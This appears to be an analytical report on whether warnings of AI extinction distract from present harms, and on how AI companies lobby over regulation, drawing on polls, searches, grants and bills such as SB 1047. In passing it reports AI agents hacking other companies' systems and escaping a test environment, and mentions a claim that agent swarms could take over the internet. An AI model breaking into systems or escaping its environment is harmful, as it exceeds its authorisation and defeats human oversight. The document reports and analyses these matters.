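A third of Americans see a high risk of human extinction, but this fear has not replaced their ordinary worries. Concern about work was already strong before Coxon's resignation. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) describes a Quinnipiac poll from March in which 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, 14 points more than a year earlier. The questions in these polls differ too much for the results to show a trend.

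Pew Research Center has asked for years whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the year ChatGPT spread and the open letters appeared. In June 2026 it was 52% again. By then, three more years of warnings had done little to raise or lower general unease about AI.

Some safety campaigners have concluded that extinction is a bad subject for winning over the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 American adults in October 2025 to find out which would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. The messages covered six themes: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of fifteen rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the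 most and least compelling. Jobs came first and children second. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

This method forces people to choose between messages, so a message can come last and still persuade someone who hears it alone. Eleven months later, Coxon's posts reached an enormous audience with the weakest theme on the list, which suggests that the messenger and the timing matter as much as the subject, although reading a post is easier than contacting a representative. The test also left out much of AI ethics, since none of its six themes was discrimination or surveillance.

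Two of the four researchers worked for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public against the risks of AI, and all four wrote as people who had been moved to act by early warnings of mortal danger. They recommend talking about jobs and children to build support for laws that would also reduce catastrophic risk. An ethics campaigner might resent the use of present harms to recruit people, but it is hard to see how a safety group that spends its advertising budget on warnings about job losses is distracting anyone from them.

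### Searches and followers

Searches are a better guide to people's attention than poll answers. In late 2023, the AI governance researcher who proposed sorting risks into grounded and speculative ones also tried to find out whether that spring's burst of alarm about extinction had drawn attention away from present harms.

Using Google searches since January 2022, he estimated how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, people and organisations. His model allowed for interest in AI generally, since that could push up everything at once. For most of the 14 he could not distinguish the effect from zero. These are the four where the 95% range excluded it, along with algorithmic bias, where it very nearly did:

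| Searches for | Effect of one standard deviation more interest in existential risk | Change in searches after spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 standard deviations | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Emily M. Bender | +0.4 | −0.1 |

An effect of 0.3 standard deviations is modest. It would move a topic from an average week to one busier than about 62% of weeks.

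Two of the four clear effects are negative, so these figures do not simply refute the distraction hypothesis. Both negative effects were on searches for subjects, while the two clear gains were for a person and a campaign group, possibly because reporters covering the extinction statement asked its critics for a quote and readers then looked up the critics but not their causes. Algorithmic bias does not fit this explanation well. Searches for copyright and AI ethics also rose considerably over the same period, so if talk of extinction held them back, it only slowed their growth.

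The researcher called this weak evidence. His model assumes that no outside factor affected interest in both extinction and, for example, copyright. If a run of copyright lawsuits happened to begin as the spring's alarm about extinction was dying down, the model would produce a negative number even if talk of extinction had not distracted anyone from copyright.

He also counted Twitter followers. Prominent critics of AI gained them at least as fast during and after the alarm as before it, and Whittaker, Narayanan and Bender each had a sudden jump. Follower counts measure fame, which a public fight increases. They are weaker evidence of whether the new followers learned about present harms such as predictive policing.

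### The resignation and the hacks

In October 2026 Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor argued that the media give existential risk more attention than better-grounded concerns. They wrote that the news that AI agents had hacked other companies' systems produced a few headlines, while Coxon's resignation and his prediction of disaster drew orders of magnitude more attention. Their explanation was that hacks are in the news every day and this one had done no known harm to ordinary people, whereas the thought of everyone dying is visceral. The Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* likewise describes many worrying developments that had failed to capture the world's attention until Coxon came along.

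Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, was much angrier. He accepted that the rushed adoption of AI could kill people on a large scale, but complained that reporters were not covering this. In his view, the industry had talked them into "hyperbolic doomsday gibberish".

The observation about the hacks is probably right, but it is weak evidence for the distraction hypothesis. Agents escaping from a test environment are a standard concern in AI safety, so both of the stories being compared are safety stories, one about something that had happened and the other about something that might. The comparison suggests that a frightening prediction gets more attention than a documented incident, which is a serious criticism of the news, but it doesn't show whether either story took space from reporting on discrimination. Narayanan had given up the distraction argument by then,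 and he could consistently think both that the press has bad priorities and that talk of extinction does not take attention away from present harms.

Nor did warnings of extinction reliably attract attention before. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's posts, with more than 100 million views, to two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's announcement that he was leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic in February 2026 had about one million in two days. All three men said roughly the same thing. (These are views on X, where a few large accounts or a change in the algorithm can make an enormous difference, and they do not measure news coverage.)

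Lichtenberg's main explanation is that anger about a present harm had made Americans more receptive to a warning about a future one, which is the reverse of the distraction hypothesis. Americans had turned against data centres between Sharma's warning and Coxon's. By September, 77% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity rates, and governors of both parties had moved to pause or restrict construction. Lichtenberg also considers an availability cascade, in which a claim, whether true or false, comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it.

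A count of news stories would be better evidence than any of these anecdotes. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles about AI from national news outlets in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to pick out the 16,312 articles that mentioned negative effects and to sort those effects into categories. An article could fall into more than one:

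| Type of harm | Articles mentioning it |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as sexual abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13% of the articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk. Outlets on the political right mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than those on the left, 9.1% against 6.8%. Existential risk appeared in only one critical article in fourteen, even though the period includes both open letters and the extinction statement, which counts against the claim that talk of extinction had taken over the news by then.

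These numbers have several limitations. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls and dead links, and the newspapers that officials read are often behind paywalls. In a sample they checked, the model had put about 15% of the effects into plainly wrong categories. They also give one average for almost three years, which could look much the same even if the share of stories on discrimination had fallen from 20% to 10% after March 2023. The count stops nearly two years before Coxon resigned, so it does not include the coverage of September 2026.

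*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), an earlier study, did look at change over time, though in less detail. It found that the share of articles about AI with language of danger or warning rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT to 44.8% after it. More of the later articles referred to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without saying which ones. Such vague warnings are a kind of distraction that the usual dispute overlooks. A reader who constantly hears that AI is risky, but not that a particular program is rejecting particular job applicants, has no specific complaint to take to her representative.

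The two camps also have little public attention to compete for. Many Americans express concern about AI when pollsters ask about it, but in Gallup's surveys only about half a percent name AI, or advancing technology generally, as the country's most important problem. A story about extinction is therefore far more likely to displace one about the cost of living than one about facial recognition. Both camps would gain more by getting the public to think about AI than by taking attention from each other.

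### Who gets the money

Buolamwini had mentioned resources as well as attention, and her own organisation is a convenient test. The search study of 2023 also listed grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations. Some of the organisations received grants both before and after the spring of 2023 or during that year, and dividing each grant by its length makes them easier to compare:

| Funder and recipient | Grant in 2021 | Grant in 2023 |
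|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 over five years (about $114,000 a year) | $1.33 million over three years (about $443,000 a year) |
| Ford to DAIR | $1 million over three years (about $333,000 a year) | $1.1 million over two years ($550,000 a year) |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $200,000 over two years ($100,000 a year) | $350,000 over two years ($175,000 a year) |

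Ford made both of its 2023 grants in August, after the extinction statement, but the list shows no renewal of a $1 million grant that MacArthur gave DAIR in 2021. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. The researcher cautioned that foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so it was too early to rule out a slower decline in funding.

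Funding for AI ethics did not decline gradually either. In October 2025 ten foundations, again including Ford and MacArthur, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme. That averages $100 million a year, though only part of it will reach people who would call themselves AI ethics researchers, because the programme's subjects include democracy, work, education and culture. On the safety side, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals in early 2025 for about $40 million of technical safety research. That was a single call from one donor, and AI companies fund much more safety work themselves, so the two figures don't show which camp has more money.

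More important for the distraction hypothesis, AI safety and AI ethics get their money from different people. Many of the effective altruists who fund AI safety would otherwise have given to global health or pandemic prevention, and were never likely to fund audits of welfare software. The Ford and MacArthur foundations increased their spending on AI during the years when talk of extinction was loudest. They might have given even more without it, but it is at least as plausible that the alarm helped persuade their boards that AI deserved a large programme.

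### What the evidence leaves out

Most of this evidence is about the public, the press and donors. Officials are different because their time is the most limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human-like, contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential governance agendas can make well-documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible. Both could be right, since voters may keep caring about discrimination while the people who draw up conference programmes lose sight of it.

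The British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 is the best example. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk. The fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The organisers said that they did not mean to play down these problems, and that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle them. That is a reasonable way to plan a summit, but it works only if those bodies and governments are doing the job, and ministers who have just spent two days hearing about AI escaping human control may feel less urgency about checking.

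## Do companies gain by warning that their own products are dangerous?

When Amodei, Altman and Musk agreed within days of each other in September 2026 that AI development should slow down, critics on the left and the right asked what they stood to gain. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, thought it was a waste of time to speculate about what the three men really believed. She argued that, whatever their beliefs, talk of existential risk gave them "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms" of AI. She also found the timing suspicious because people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms.

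But a convenient subject does not earn anybody money by itself. Apart from any effect on the news, critics have suggested three ways a company could gain from its own warnings:

- Advertising: a product that could end humanity must be powerful, so customers and investors will want it.
- Escape from liability: if people blame the machine, or if special new rules replace ordinary law, the company pays less for the harm it does.
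- Regulatory capture: strict rules that only the largest companies can afford keep competitors out.

Timnit Gebru made all three arguments in an interview on 1 October, two days after Trump and several chief executives signed a set of voluntary safety standards. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, Goodman (2026) reports that she said the executives were "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should have been discussing faulty and unreliable systems. She said they were lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid liability under existing laws, and called this regulatory capture.

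But self-policing is nearly the opposite of capture by strict rules, because a company that polices itself has escaped regulation. To shut out its competitors, a company needs strict rules and somebody to enforce them.

### Danger as advertising

In *AI Could Be Dangerous. I Am Just As Wary Of The Tech CEOs*, the former Republican congressman Adam Kinzinger argues that Altman's warnings are advertising. Altman spent much of the previous two years predicting that AI would eliminate huge amounts of human work, and Kinzinger thinks he was telling every investor that they must not miss the boom.

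He is probably right about that prediction, but it is about jobs. AI that can do the work of half an office appeals to employers. Warning them that nobody may be able to control it is a strange way to sell it, because businesses pay for reliability and the warning implies that the AI might not do what they ask.

Big Technology, a newsletter about the industry, similarly objects that politicians were using the researchers' warnings to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies needed rapid growth to justify their valuations and prepare to sell shares to the public. It concludes that if the warnings were an attempt at marketing, they were "a massive failure". It adds that speaking out can be good marketing for the whistleblowers, who may get book deals and jobs with campaign groups, though this does not make them wrong.

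The markets provide only weak evidence. Lennard noted that AI stocks had fallen in the days around the September warnings, which counts against the idea that the warnings worked as advertising. But Anthropic and OpenAI had not yet listed their shares, so the fall was in other companies' shares, and share prices move for many reasons. By 1 December Anthropic had gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). The warnings had not ruined the company, but nobody knows whether investors would have paid more or less without them.

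Years earlier, Anthropic had used a simpler way to attract investors, which was the prospect of a lasting lead over rivals. In a 2023 pitch that the news site TechCrunch obtained, it predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". An investor could find that attractive without considering whether AI could cause human extinction.

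In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest a different financial motive. Anthropic and OpenAI were spending their investors' money quickly, and a slowdown could ease that pressure. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, but if they all slow down together, each can spend less on computing without falling behind. This could explain why executives want an agreement, though not why they would justify it by warning of the end of the world. Anthropic has also accepted some delay without an agreement. Amodei announced on 30 November that it had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

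The companies' treatment of their own staff also counts against the advertising argument. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer on the safety side, discusses interviews about existential risk with current and, mostly, former employees of AI companies. He says that companies discourage current staff from talking about the subject, mainly through cultural pressure, and that some employees need permission, especially at Anthropic. A company that wanted to spread alarm would presumably let them talk. But it could still want to control the message, with the chief executive warning about AI in general while nobody discusses the faults of the company's next model.

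### Blaming the machine

The liability argument starts with how people describe accidents. Ringer (2026), in *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*, argues that companies "launder responsibility to the tools they build". Executives say AI may disempower humanity of its own volition, though people at their companies decided to build it. Ringer makes the same point about the Hugging Face incident, where a headline about rogue agents leaves out the people who ran the tests.

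Ringer's other example is a declaration by 27 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" criticizes companies that treat famous open problems as benchmarks and rush out results in ways that the signatories think harm mathematics, although its title sounds like a complaint about software.

Ringer is right that this language can hide human decisions, but a court would not necessarily excuse the company. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that it could have foreseen the harm. A chief executive who has publicly warned that AI agents might escape will find it hard to argue later that nobody could have foreseen it, so his warnings may make his company easier to sue.

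Accepting a modest duty to warn can protect a company from a potentially much larger one, if the law provides for it. In 1965 the US Congress required health warnings on cigarette packets, and in 1969 it revised the law. The Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that the revised law barred smokers from suing on the grounds that cigarette advertisements after 1969 should have carried stronger warnings.

People have proposed similar exchanges for AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would protect developers from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI if they volunteered for inspection by government-approved private bodies. Critics on the right suspect that the largest companies want something like this. In *Against the Doomers*, the conservative broadcaster Erick Erickson asks why no one calling for regulation is asking for strict liability,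 under which a company pays for the harm its product does even if it was careful. Wimbish and Dayen, writing in a left-wing magazine, ask why anyone should panic when existing laws are available.

Congress has been under pressure to grant AI developers immunity, but the arguments for it have not been about extinction. Public Citizen (2025), a consumer group, told a congressional committee in December 2025 that Congress was facing demands, made "under the banner of 'innovation'", to give developers broad immunity, weaken regulators and override state laws.

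The companies have also been reluctant to discuss who should pay for harm. At a New York City Council hearing on 5 October 2026, the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta about legal liability when a model causes serious financial harm or death. She was frustrated by the lack of direct answers, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Google's representative did say that anything illegal without AI is still illegal with it. This is close to Gebru's view of the law, though the principle is harder for a company to accept when a victim sues.

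### Rules that only the largest companies can meet

Many conservatives and investors agree with Gebru's accusation of regulatory capture. Townhall's *What’s Really Behind the Call to Regulate AI* (2026) says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take nearly 90% of AI revenue and could easily pay for the evaluations, licences and approved auditors that they recommend. OpenAI can employ a building full of lawyers, it says, but "three guys in a garage cannot". If obeying a new law cost every AI company $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.05% of it, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. The large company could support the law and still come out ahead if the start-up closed.

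Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in technology start-ups, put this argument in a form that many others have copied. His 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World" borrowed a model that the economist Bruce Yandle had published forty years earlier. Baptists in the American South supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws. Bootleggers profited because people who could not buy a drink from a legal shop bought it from them.

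Andreessen uses "Baptists" for people who sincerely fear AI and "bootleggers" for chief executives who would make more money if the government protected a cartel of AI companies from start-ups and open models. R Street, a free-market think tank, also calls AI safety advocates the Baptists. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

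The model does not require anyone to lie, since the Baptists mean what they say. Townhall likewise grants that the executives' fears may be sincere. But the model also fits the people who use it, because opponents of AI regulation include both libertarians who sincerely dislike it and investors who would lose money from it. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study of industry influence by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, lists Andreessen and his firm among those whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests.

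We have good reason to expect AI companies to capture their regulators. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than their regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Officials who realise how little they know ask the experts, who mostly work for those firms. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the developers to write rules for AI, according to Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech*. Evan Greer of the digital rights group Fight for the Future disagreed. She thought the executives' warnings deserved attention, but that Congress should get its advice on what to do from independent experts and affected communities.

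However, the framework for private governance points out that in recent decades technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out, and have more often exploited rules that already existed. It adds that a powerful AI regulator would also attract lobbying from lawyers, doctors, media companies and other groups whose incomes AI threatens, and that these groups might be more successful than AI developers at shaping its rules in their favor.

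In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposed that companies should have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it, that government agencies or organisations those agencies license should test it, and that the government should be able to block its release. Hot Air, a conservative site, objects that many of the likely inspectors share funders and personal ties with Anthropic. Even if Amodei's motives were pure, an inspector who depends on a company's friends for money may hesitate to fail its model. The government could largely solve this problem by choosing and paying the inspectors itself.

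### Are the warnings sincere?

Alexander (2026), a psychiatrist and blogger who has written about AI risk for many years, replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that all these stories are clearly false. Alexander argues that experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside, that the executives held these views before they had AI companies, and that such a plot would be incredibly stupid.

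To support his first point, he cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, confirms the 2024 round in its *FAQ*.

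The figure is plausible, but at the high end of what the group had found before. In its 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 researchers and asked about such outcomes in several ways:

| What researchers considered in 2023 | Share who gave it at least a 10% chance |
|---|---|
| Extinction or severe disempowerment, in three wordings | 41.2% to 51.4% |
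| An "extremely bad" outcome from human-level AI, such as extinction | 38% |

The share depended on the wording of the question, IFLScience reports. With the most general wording, half of the researchers surveyed put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 5% or more, so the typical respondent was far less worried than Coxon. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking for such a probability promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. That could raise the estimates, although respondents who thought the idea absurd could answer zero.

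These totals don't show that outsiders are as worried as insiders, because they don't separate the two groups. Academics are not always outsiders, since many depend on companies for funding and computing power. Alexander also says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but in the same paragraph he says that Hinton left Google to speak out. Still, the survey is good evidence against the idea that company executives invented the worry. Many people who have little to gain from the worry share it, and some have risked money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

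Alexander's evidence for the second point is better. In October 2013, when Amodei did not work in technology, he took part in a long discussion with Yudkowsky and others about how to deal with the risk from superintelligence. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they could be made to cooperate. Nine years later, he proposed much the same thing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman also wrote in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

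This makes it very unlikely that the two men made up their fears to sell shares in 2026. But Alexander's first two points are only about whether people believe what they say. Lennard had already set that question aside, and Andreessen's model still works if the Baptists are sincere.

His third point does concern effects. If warnings lead to pauses and angry voters, a company that issues them for profit has made a mistake. But an executive could wrongly expect to get the benefit of a warning without the backlash. Kinzinger thinks something like this happened when the industry spent two years frightening people and then found they didn't want data centres.

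Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a third position in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They complain that nearly everyone assumes the people raising the alarm are either benevolent geniuses or evil ones. They think the warnings are sincere but mistaken, and make AI less safe. The response to Coxon's resignation was so unanimous that many people assumed somebody had coordinated it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this, and think safety researchers had been waiting for a newsworthy event that would let them speak to the public.

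Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the safety camp that governments spend far too little on preventing disasters. In 2019, experts warned of a pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people and estimated that preparing for one would cost most countries a dollar or two per person each year. Governments did not pay, and even after COVID-19 they funded only a fraction of what was needed. Narayanan and Kapoor think cybersecurity is in an even worse state. They say Amodei's claim that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet deserves study.

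They disagree with the safety camp about the remedy. They think AI amplifies existing dangers, so a government worried about engineered diseases should prepare for outbreaks rather than rely on making AI models refuse to help. In their 2025 essay, they argued that trying to restrict powerful AI to a few companies would make society more fragile, because a failure at one of them could affect everyone. If they are right, sincere warnings could lead to the concentration of power that critics suspect the companies want.

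But pandemics are an awkward example for anyone who wants calmer warnings, because governments mostly ignored the experts' sober, well-supported reports. Narayanan and Kapoor say they find it hard not to sympathise with people who want to speak more loudly.

### What the companies did about binding laws

A company's response to a bill is better evidence than its chief executive's essays. California's SB 1047 was an early test, because it dealt with the catastrophes that several chief executives had warned about. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. Its final version covered models that used enormous computing power and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut the model down. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to mass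 casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

The capture argument predicts that large companies would welcome such a law. Most of them did not:

| Company | Earlier statements about catastrophe | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman signed the extinction statement | Opposed |
| Google | Hassabis signed the extinction statement | Opposed |
| Anthropic | Amodei signed the extinction statement | Asked for changes, then gave cautious support |
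| Meta | Its chief AI scientist dismissed the danger | Opposed |
| xAI | Musk signed the pause letter | Musk supported it |

OpenAI told Wiener in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that such rules should come from the national government. Wiener answered that he would also prefer a national law but doubted that Congress would pass one. He added that leaving California would not exempt a company from the bill, which applied to any company that did business there.

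In July, Anthropic asked Wiener to drop a proposed state agency and to limit the state's power to punish a company before any harm had happened. It wanted companies to be answerable for a catastrophe if their safety plans had been inadequate. Wiener accepted many of the changes, and in August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. The legislature passed it, and Newsom vetoed it in September.

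Little of this looks like an attempt to shut out small competitors. The bill did not apply to a start-up that spent $5 million training a model, and three of the largest companies opposed it. Anthropic wanted weaker enforcement, which a company seeking a barrier against its rivals would be unlikely to ask for. Anthropic did accept some liability, but it was for catastrophes and would not have helped a rejected job applicant.

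The capture argument is stronger for open models. Meta releases its models' weights, and a duty to prevent catastrophic misuse is harder to meet once strangers have copies. Start-ups that build on those models might have lost access to later ones. These problems would explain why Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed SB 1047, but not why OpenAI and Google did. Erickson thinks Meta's open models are the real target of the 2026 proposals.

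OpenAI's conduct in Europe fits a simpler explanation, that the company wanted to be known for supporting regulation while facing as little of it as possible. The EU's AI Act imposes strict requirements, including record-keeping and human oversight, on systems classified as "high risk". In 2022 lawmakers were considering whether to put general-purpose models in this category. That September OpenAI sent officials a paper arguing that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", although customers could put it to risky uses. *Time* magazine published the document in June 2023.

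By the end of May 2023, Altman had become a prominent advocate of regulation. On 16 May he told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. On 24 May he said in London that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but on 26 May he said it had no plans to leave. On 30 May he signed the statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

The text the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 did not treat every general-purpose model as high risk, but it gave the developers of these models separate duties. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the same change as OpenAI, so it is unclear how much difference OpenAI made. There was a case for OpenAI's position, since the same model can write birthday poems and screen job applicants. But one might expect a company that thinks its technology could end humanity to ask for more than rules on how customers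 use it.

On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned, OpenAI published an essay by its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, that called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four California bills, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*. OpenAI also supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that would place outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies. OpenAI may have changed its mind after its agents broke into Hugging Face, but the capture argument would also predict this support from a company that now has a large business to protect.

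A paper published that September by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, warns of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies. It notes that the industry's proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. A company that helps write the rules can gain just by deciding which harms inspectors look for. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes Miranda Bogen, a co-author of the paper who once led work on responsible AI at Meta, as saying that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour without other tools.

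By early October the warnings had led to no binding national law. Trump and the executives had signed a voluntary pact of 308 words, which David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, called "no substitute for hard law". Associated Press' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation* (2026) found investors in San Francisco delighted with the government's hands-off approach. The executives had not got strict rules that would keep out competitors, if that was their aim. The outcome was much closer to self-regulation, which Gebru said they wanted, though Trump had opposed regulation before any of them spoke.

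### How companies usually influence policy

Private lobbying tells more about a company's aims than its public warnings, but outsiders rarely see it. Wei and colleagues therefore interviewed experts on AI policy in January and February 2024. They held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and others, mostly in the United States, and deliberately included nobody who was then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most:

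| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering officials towards some problems and remedies and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding researchers or giving them computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or sharing only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Using technical prestige or fame to win trust | 7 |
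| Media capture | Influencing what reporters say | 7 |

The high score for agenda-setting supports the critics of extinction talk less than it may seem, because the experts mostly described companies arguing that America had to beat China, that safety rules would hurt innovation, or that open models help the economy. One AI ethics researcher did describe a kind of distraction that doesn't depend on talk of extinction, complaining that companies keep attention on chatbots and image generators so that officials overlook police and military uses.

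Most of the experts in the study by Wei and colleagues feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three suggested that companies might use regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted it. One said that regulatory barriers to entry do not matter when training a model costs a billion dollars, because that cost already keeps small companies out. Most also thought that companies had not yet captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues write that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

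Seventeen interviews cannot measure how common each channel is, and seeing a list may lead an expert to name something that would not otherwise have come to mind. But Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result from different evidence in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*. They read 100 news articles, 75 from Reuters and the rest from their own collection, and found 249 examples of methods companies use to capture regulation. In 49 of the articles, they also found arguments justifying these methods. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of all the articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15%. They sorted the arguments into eleven types, none of which was about catastrophe.

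The absence of catastrophe from the findings is striking because a third of the Reuters articles came from the months around the British AI Safety Summit, where extinction was widely discussed. Birhane and most of her colleagues also come from AI ethics and had no reason to protect the safety field. Their coding was difficult, though. Before the researchers discussed their disagreements, the two people who read each article had named exactly the same methods for only 21 of the 100 articles. The researchers were also looking for arguments against regulation, so they might not have counted an executive's request for more of it.

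Both studies also describe a younger industry. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said AI companies were not trying to build barriers through regulation because they had not yet made money from their products. By the end of 2026 that reason no longer applied to Anthropic or OpenAI, so their opposition to strict rules in 2023 and 2024 is a poor guide to what they will want next.

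## How have companies used the language of ethics and of safety?

In 2023, while other technology executives warned about extinction, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, argued that such warnings distracted from more immediate problems. On 31 October, shortly before attending the British government's AI Safety Summit, he posted that he hoped it would concentrate on "current problems", such as how to make AI-generated content detectable (DailyAI, 2023). The next day he told BBC radio that speculative and futuristic predictions should not crowd out "proximate challenges", by which he meant the use of AI in the following year's elections (Forrest, 2023, *AI could be used to interfere with 2024 elections, Nick Clegg warns*). He also compared fear of AI to past moral panics about video games, radio and the bicycle (Hogg, 2023, *Meta exec and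 former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*).

Many AI ethics researchers would have agreed with Clegg about priorities, but they wanted strict laws on present harms, and Meta was lobbying against several of those laws. That September, during the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, Meta sent national governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles. *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that the document showed the positions of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council in three columns and "Meta's suggestion" in a fourth.

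In that document Meta (2023) argued that foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build other products, "are not inherently risky" because the danger depends on how people use them. It asked lawmakers to drop the proposed duties for their developers. These are its positions on four problems that already existed:

| Present problem | Meta's position |
|---|---|
| People cannot tell that content is AI-generated | Supported labelling |
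| Campaigns use AI to influence elections | Opposed listing such systems as high-risk, because other EU law covered them |
| Developers train models on copyrighted work | Opposed a duty to disclose the material in the AI Act |
| Foundation models use a lot of energy | Objected to reporting their environmental impact |

Meta had a reasonable point about elections, since the EU's Digital Services Act already required the largest platforms to assess risks to them. But Clegg's example of a "current problem" was also the one that would burden Meta least. Labelling AI-generated content helps a social network because its users dislike being fooled. Meta has kept its word on labelling. It announced its policy in February 2024, and in July 2026 it said it would sign the EU's code on the transparency of AI-generated content, according to Reinisch's *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on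 Transparency* (2026). In 2025, however, it had refused to sign the EU's code for general-purpose models, which covers copyright and, for the most capable models, catastrophic risks. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the Act, according to ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*.

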